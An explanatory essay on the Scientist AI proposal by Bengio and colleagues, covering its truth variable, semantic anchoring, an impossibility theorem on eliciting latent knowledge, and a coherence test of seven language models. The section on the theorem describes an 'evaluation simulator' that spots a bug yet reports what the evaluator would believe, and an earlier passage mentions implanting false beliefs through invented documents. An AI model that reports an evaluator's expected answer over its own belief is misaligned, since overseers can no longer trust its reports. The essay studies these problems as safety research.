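The proposal's third reason is the argument from contradiction. Records of what the inspector and the council said place few constraints on each other, but their claims about the bridge can't both be true. If the model gives one claim a high probability, it has to give the other a low one, and that affects everything else it infers about the inspector, the council and the beam.

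This argument is better than the one based on negation alone. The truth variable has to predict observed data, so consistency doesn't have to identify the truth in a set of yes-or-no answers by itself. The truth variable would also protect the system against some forms of misinformation. Earlier experiments implanted false beliefs in ordinary language models by training them on thousands of documents from an invented world. The Scientist AI would treat each such document only as evidence that somebody wrote it, and the truth of the claim would be one of several possible explanations for why they did. But the system would still come to believe the false claim if it trusted the writers and had no conflicting evidence.

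### What is proved and what is assumed

The paper contains formal proofs, but none of them shows that the predictor would learn what "true" means. Bengio and colleagues are careful to label which statements are theorems and which are assumptions or informal claims:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The loss is zero only at the posterior | requirement for the design |
| "x is true" is among the explanations of any assertion of x | requirement for the design |
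| Factual variables play a central part in the models that dominate the posterior ("factual latent dominance") | assumption |
| The predictor doesn't confidently exclude the intended meaning of a statement ("adequate semantics") | assumption |
| The predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask | assumption |
| Predictions that are confident where the posterior isn't become vanishingly rare | proved from convergence |
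| Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor | bound proved from a further condition on training |
| The predictor is accurate | informal claim based on the assumptions |

The proof about confident predictions relies on the convergence assumption. If the predictor gives a statement a probability above 95 percent when the posterior gives it less than 90 percent, the two differ by more than 5 percentage points, and under the assumption such gaps become rare. The posterior can be confidently wrong if the data or the prior are bad, so even a predictor that matches it perfectly could assert falsehoods.

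Bengio and colleagues also specify what the first stage must do without providing a complete algorithm for it. Someone has to decide, for example, which scientific statements count as proven or directly observed. The proposal uses "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but treats scientific theories in general as things that people have said. If a misconception entered the data as a factual observation, the system would treat it as true and use it to judge other claims.

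### Coherence does not fix what the variable means

The statement "an informed engineer would say that the bridge is unsafe" also has a posterior probability, and the posterior is coherent over all such statements. A consistent engineer's opinions are a coherent alternative to truth, and so is a weighted average of several such engineers' opinions. A predictor that answered questions about bridges with one engineer's opinions or with the weighted average would also pass the averaging test, because both ways of computing the answer would give the same opinion.

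The loss rules this out only if the prior gives each variable the right name. The loss is zero only at the posterior, which treats the bridge and the engineer's opinion as separate variables. But swapping the names "the bridge is unsafe" and "an informed engineer would say that the bridge is unsafe" throughout the prior gives another prior that explains the inspectors' reports equally well. A predictor that perfectly matches the posterior from this swapped prior will answer a question about the bridge with the engineer's opinion.

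Bengio and colleagues define each variable as true when the sentence that names it is true. This definition gives the variable's intended meaning but isn't part of the data, so training has to establish that meaning through the prior, the model of how sources come to say what they say, and the factual observations that serve as anchors.

### The reply from compression

Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and call their answer semantic anchoring. The same words describe both the unobserved fact and what people assert, so the shortest description of the data should use one shared representation for both. That representation has to fit paraphrases, translations, entailments, contradictions, measurements and reports from many sources. A variable with a different, hidden meaning would fit only some of these records, and the model would need extra description to cover the exceptions.

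This reply works well against arbitrary alternatives, such as a variable that means "unsafe" for most bridges and "safe" for those built on a Tuesday. Informed opinion is harder to rule out because it also keeps its value across paraphrases and translations, mostly respects entailments, and is causally closer to the reports than the fact is. If engineers' reports depend on the bridge only through what engineers believe, then a model that already includes their beliefs can't predict the reports any better by adding the fact.

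An invented example shows when compression would favour the fact. Suppose half of all bridges are unsafe. Ten engineers report on each bridge, and all ten repeat a shared view that is wrong for 5 percent of bridges. One gauge also gives a reading for each bridge, which is right 99 percent of the time. The reading then contradicts the shared view for 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.9 percent of bridges.

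A model with one hidden variable per bridge can give the shortest possible description of these data by treating the engineers as infallible and the gauge as wrong 5.9 percent of the time. Even if that variable is named "the bridge is unsafe", it represents the engineers' opinion. Adding a second variable for the actual state of the bridge would not make the description any shorter.

With a second, independent gauge, both readings usually contradict the engineers at once when the engineers are wrong, and a model of opinion alone can't predict this pattern. Encoding the two readings takes about 0.65 bits per bridge with that model and about 0.44 with a model that has separate variables for fact and opinion. The second model saves about 206 bits over 1,000 bridges, so the extra variable is worthwhile if describing it takes fewer bits than that.

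Compression can therefore separate truth from opinion if the data contain repeated evidence that doesn't depend on the same opinion, such as independent measurements or sources who don't share the engineers' mistakes. Physics and medicine have plenty of such evidence, but there is much less about people's motives or an AI system's intentions. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the Scientist AI can only infer them.

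Under the proposal, the predictor should express uncertainty or decline to answer where the anchoring is weak. An exact posterior would do something like this. With only one gauge per bridge, it would keep both readings of the variable, weighted by the prior. But a trained network only approximates the posterior and might settle on one reading. Its answers would then look confident, and a consistency check wouldn't reveal if that reading was wrong.

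The researchers treat their two assumptions about meaning as hypotheses to test in a working system. They propose to:

- read the Explainer's proposals to see whether facts play a central part
- ask about the same claim in both forms, as a fact and as something somebody said
- reword and translate statements, and check for contradictions and failed entailments
- test subjects in which nearly all the training records were communication acts

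The second test could detect a complete failure, in which the system gives "x" and "experts say x" the same probability even when there is reason to think the experts are wrong. The third test would not detect the informed engineer. To separate truth from informed opinion, the researchers would need claims on which the experts were wrong and a measurement withheld from the training data.

### An impossibility theorem about eliciting knowledge

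A system could also learn the right variable and then fail to report it. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge, or training a capable AI system to report what it believes, including on matters its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proved that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee this.

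A diagram represents the world as variables joined by causal arrows. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't directly check an answer about it, and no arrow runs from the sunshine to the reward. An answer is honest if it is the value the system considers most probable, and truthful if it is correct.

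An evaluator judges the system's answers, and the system gets a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues compare an honest system with an evaluation simulator, which says whatever the evaluator would believe. They prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.
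- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

Their example for the second result is a system that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels simple programs, and every label is right. Later, people ask the system about programs with subtle bugs that the engineer would miss. The proof goes as follows:

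1. During training, the correct answer is always the engineer's answer, so rewarding either one leads to the same best behaviour.
2. A system that always gives the engineer's answer therefore gets the highest possible reward in training.
3. The training method is indifferent between systems that get the highest reward, so it may produce this one.
4. When the system meets a bug that the engineer would miss, it calls the program correct, even though it has found the bug.

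The argument depends mostly on the third step. Friedl and colleagues use "indifferent" to mean that, for all the developers know, the training could produce either system. They claim more broadly in the abstract that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest system with certainty, but the theorem requires indifference. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely training is to produce an evaluation simulator, so a method that nearly always produced honest systems would still satisfy it.

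The theorem also assumes that the developers and the system share the same set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. It further assumes that the system observes its inputs correctly and answers with a single best guess instead of a probability. Assuming shared variables and unambiguous questions sets aside the main difficulty with the Scientist AI's truth variable, which is whether the words "the bridge is unsafe" refer to the bridge at all. The theorem therefore applies even if that difficulty is solved.

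### Whether a consistency penalty escapes the theorem

Friedl and colleagues don't discuss consistency penalties, but under their definition of indifference, a penalty would help only if it made the evaluation simulator score worse than the honest system. It can do this if the developers also apply it to questions they can't label, and if the evaluator's opinions on those questions are inconsistent.

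Suppose the engineer would say that a function sorts every list correctly but, if asked separately, would say that it fails on lists with repeated items. A system that copied both answers would incur the penalty. It could remove the contradiction either by saying that the function doesn't sort every list correctly, which is true, or by saying that it handles repeated items, which is false. The penalty would therefore rule out an exact copy of the engineer's opinions, but not a consistent version of them that keeps the error. If the engineer's opinions were already consistent, the penalty would change nothing. Friedl and colleagues also prove a more general lemma that covers this case. Whenever two goals lead to the same best behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that favours neither goal may produce a system that pursues the wrong one.

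Penalizing contradictions among a system's best guesses could discourage honesty. The shares of the three speakers at the start were coherent as probabilities, but turning each one into a yes or a no produced a contradiction. An honest system with those probabilities would contradict itself in the same way if it reported only its best guesses, and would have to misreport at least one belief to avoid the penalty. Developers can prevent this by asking for probabilities and applying the constraints to those, as the Scientist AI does.

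Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to the Scientist AI, citing its 2025 version. Ward is an author of both papers. The results don't apply straightforwardly, because the predictor isn't rewarded for matching an evaluator's answers. The design also requires a loss with exactly one minimum, and training that reliably reached it wouldn't be indifferent. If LawZero could build such a loss, and the posterior attached the right meaning to each statement, the theorem's conclusion wouldn't follow.

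In practice, people can compute a loss only from the prior and the records. For a claim that nobody has measured, the records may fit the fact and the informed opinion equally well, so that only the prior favours one over the other. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, which people can inspect, but the network could also hold beliefs that it never states. Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, because the predictor would be dangerous only if its errors were coordinated towards a serious harm.

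### Testing the law of total probability

The Scientist AI would be trained to make its direct answers match its averages over explanations. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested in October how closely seven current language models already do this without such training. The rule is the law of total probability. If z ranges over the possible states of something unobserved, then:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

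In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the prompt gives their past records. The correct probability that one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability that the plant will close is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked each model for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

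The residual is the difference between the direct answer and the model's own average, measured in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. A model that got every part right but answered 0.40 directly would have a residual of 0.41. Near 50 percent, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 2.5 percentage points.

Other items asked about faults in machines and about claims made up of several parts. Some stated every probability, and others used words such as "usually". Every item had an exact correct answer, but for the verbal items it came from hidden numbers that the models had to guess. The table gives residuals and errors as averages in log-odds, and the correlation is a rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer.

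| Model | Residual | Correlation with error | Error when the residual is at most 0.1 | Own average closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 39% |
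| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 44% |

The two most coherent models were within about 2 percentage points of their own averages. All seven models were nearly coherent on the artificial items that stated every probability, and most did much worse on claims with several parts described in words. Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most coherent models reasoned for 400 to 500 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, while DeepSeek reasoned for about 16,900.

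Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting inconsistency. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but most of GLM's changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's remained under every wording. The lasting part varied from question to question, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove it.

A correlation of 0.40 to 0.62 seems to suggest that incoherence is a good sign of error, and in practice it can be, since nobody needs the correct answer to calculate a residual. But Potash points out that part of the link is arithmetical. In log-odds, the residual r is the direct answer's error minus the average's error, so:

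|r| ≤ |error of the direct answer| + |error of the average|

If the residual is 0.6, at least one of the two estimates is wrong by 0.3 or more. Even if the two errors were unrelated, normally distributed and equally large on average, the residual would have a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the direct answer's error. The mixture of easy and hard questions probably raises this correlation, because both estimates are nearly right when the prompt gives all the numbers and both can be far off when it doesn't.

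The inequality doesn't imply that a small residual means a small error, because a model that is wrong by the same amount in both estimates has a residual of zero. Answers with residuals of at most 0.1 were still wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, though some of that error may come from how the models turned words into numbers. The test also doesn't address what the Scientist AI's truth variable would mean, because the prompts explain what each unobserved variable is and how it affects the reports.

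A large residual doesn't show which estimate to trust, either. When the two estimates were more than 0.5 apart, Gemini's average was closer to the truth in 64 percent of cases, but Claude Haiku's was closer in only 28 percent. Across all questions, every model's average was closer less than half the time, and using the average reduced the mean error for only three of the seven models, by at most 0.07. The Scientist AI would average over explanations to improve its answers, but for most of these models, which haven't been trained to do this, averaging would make the answers slightly worse.
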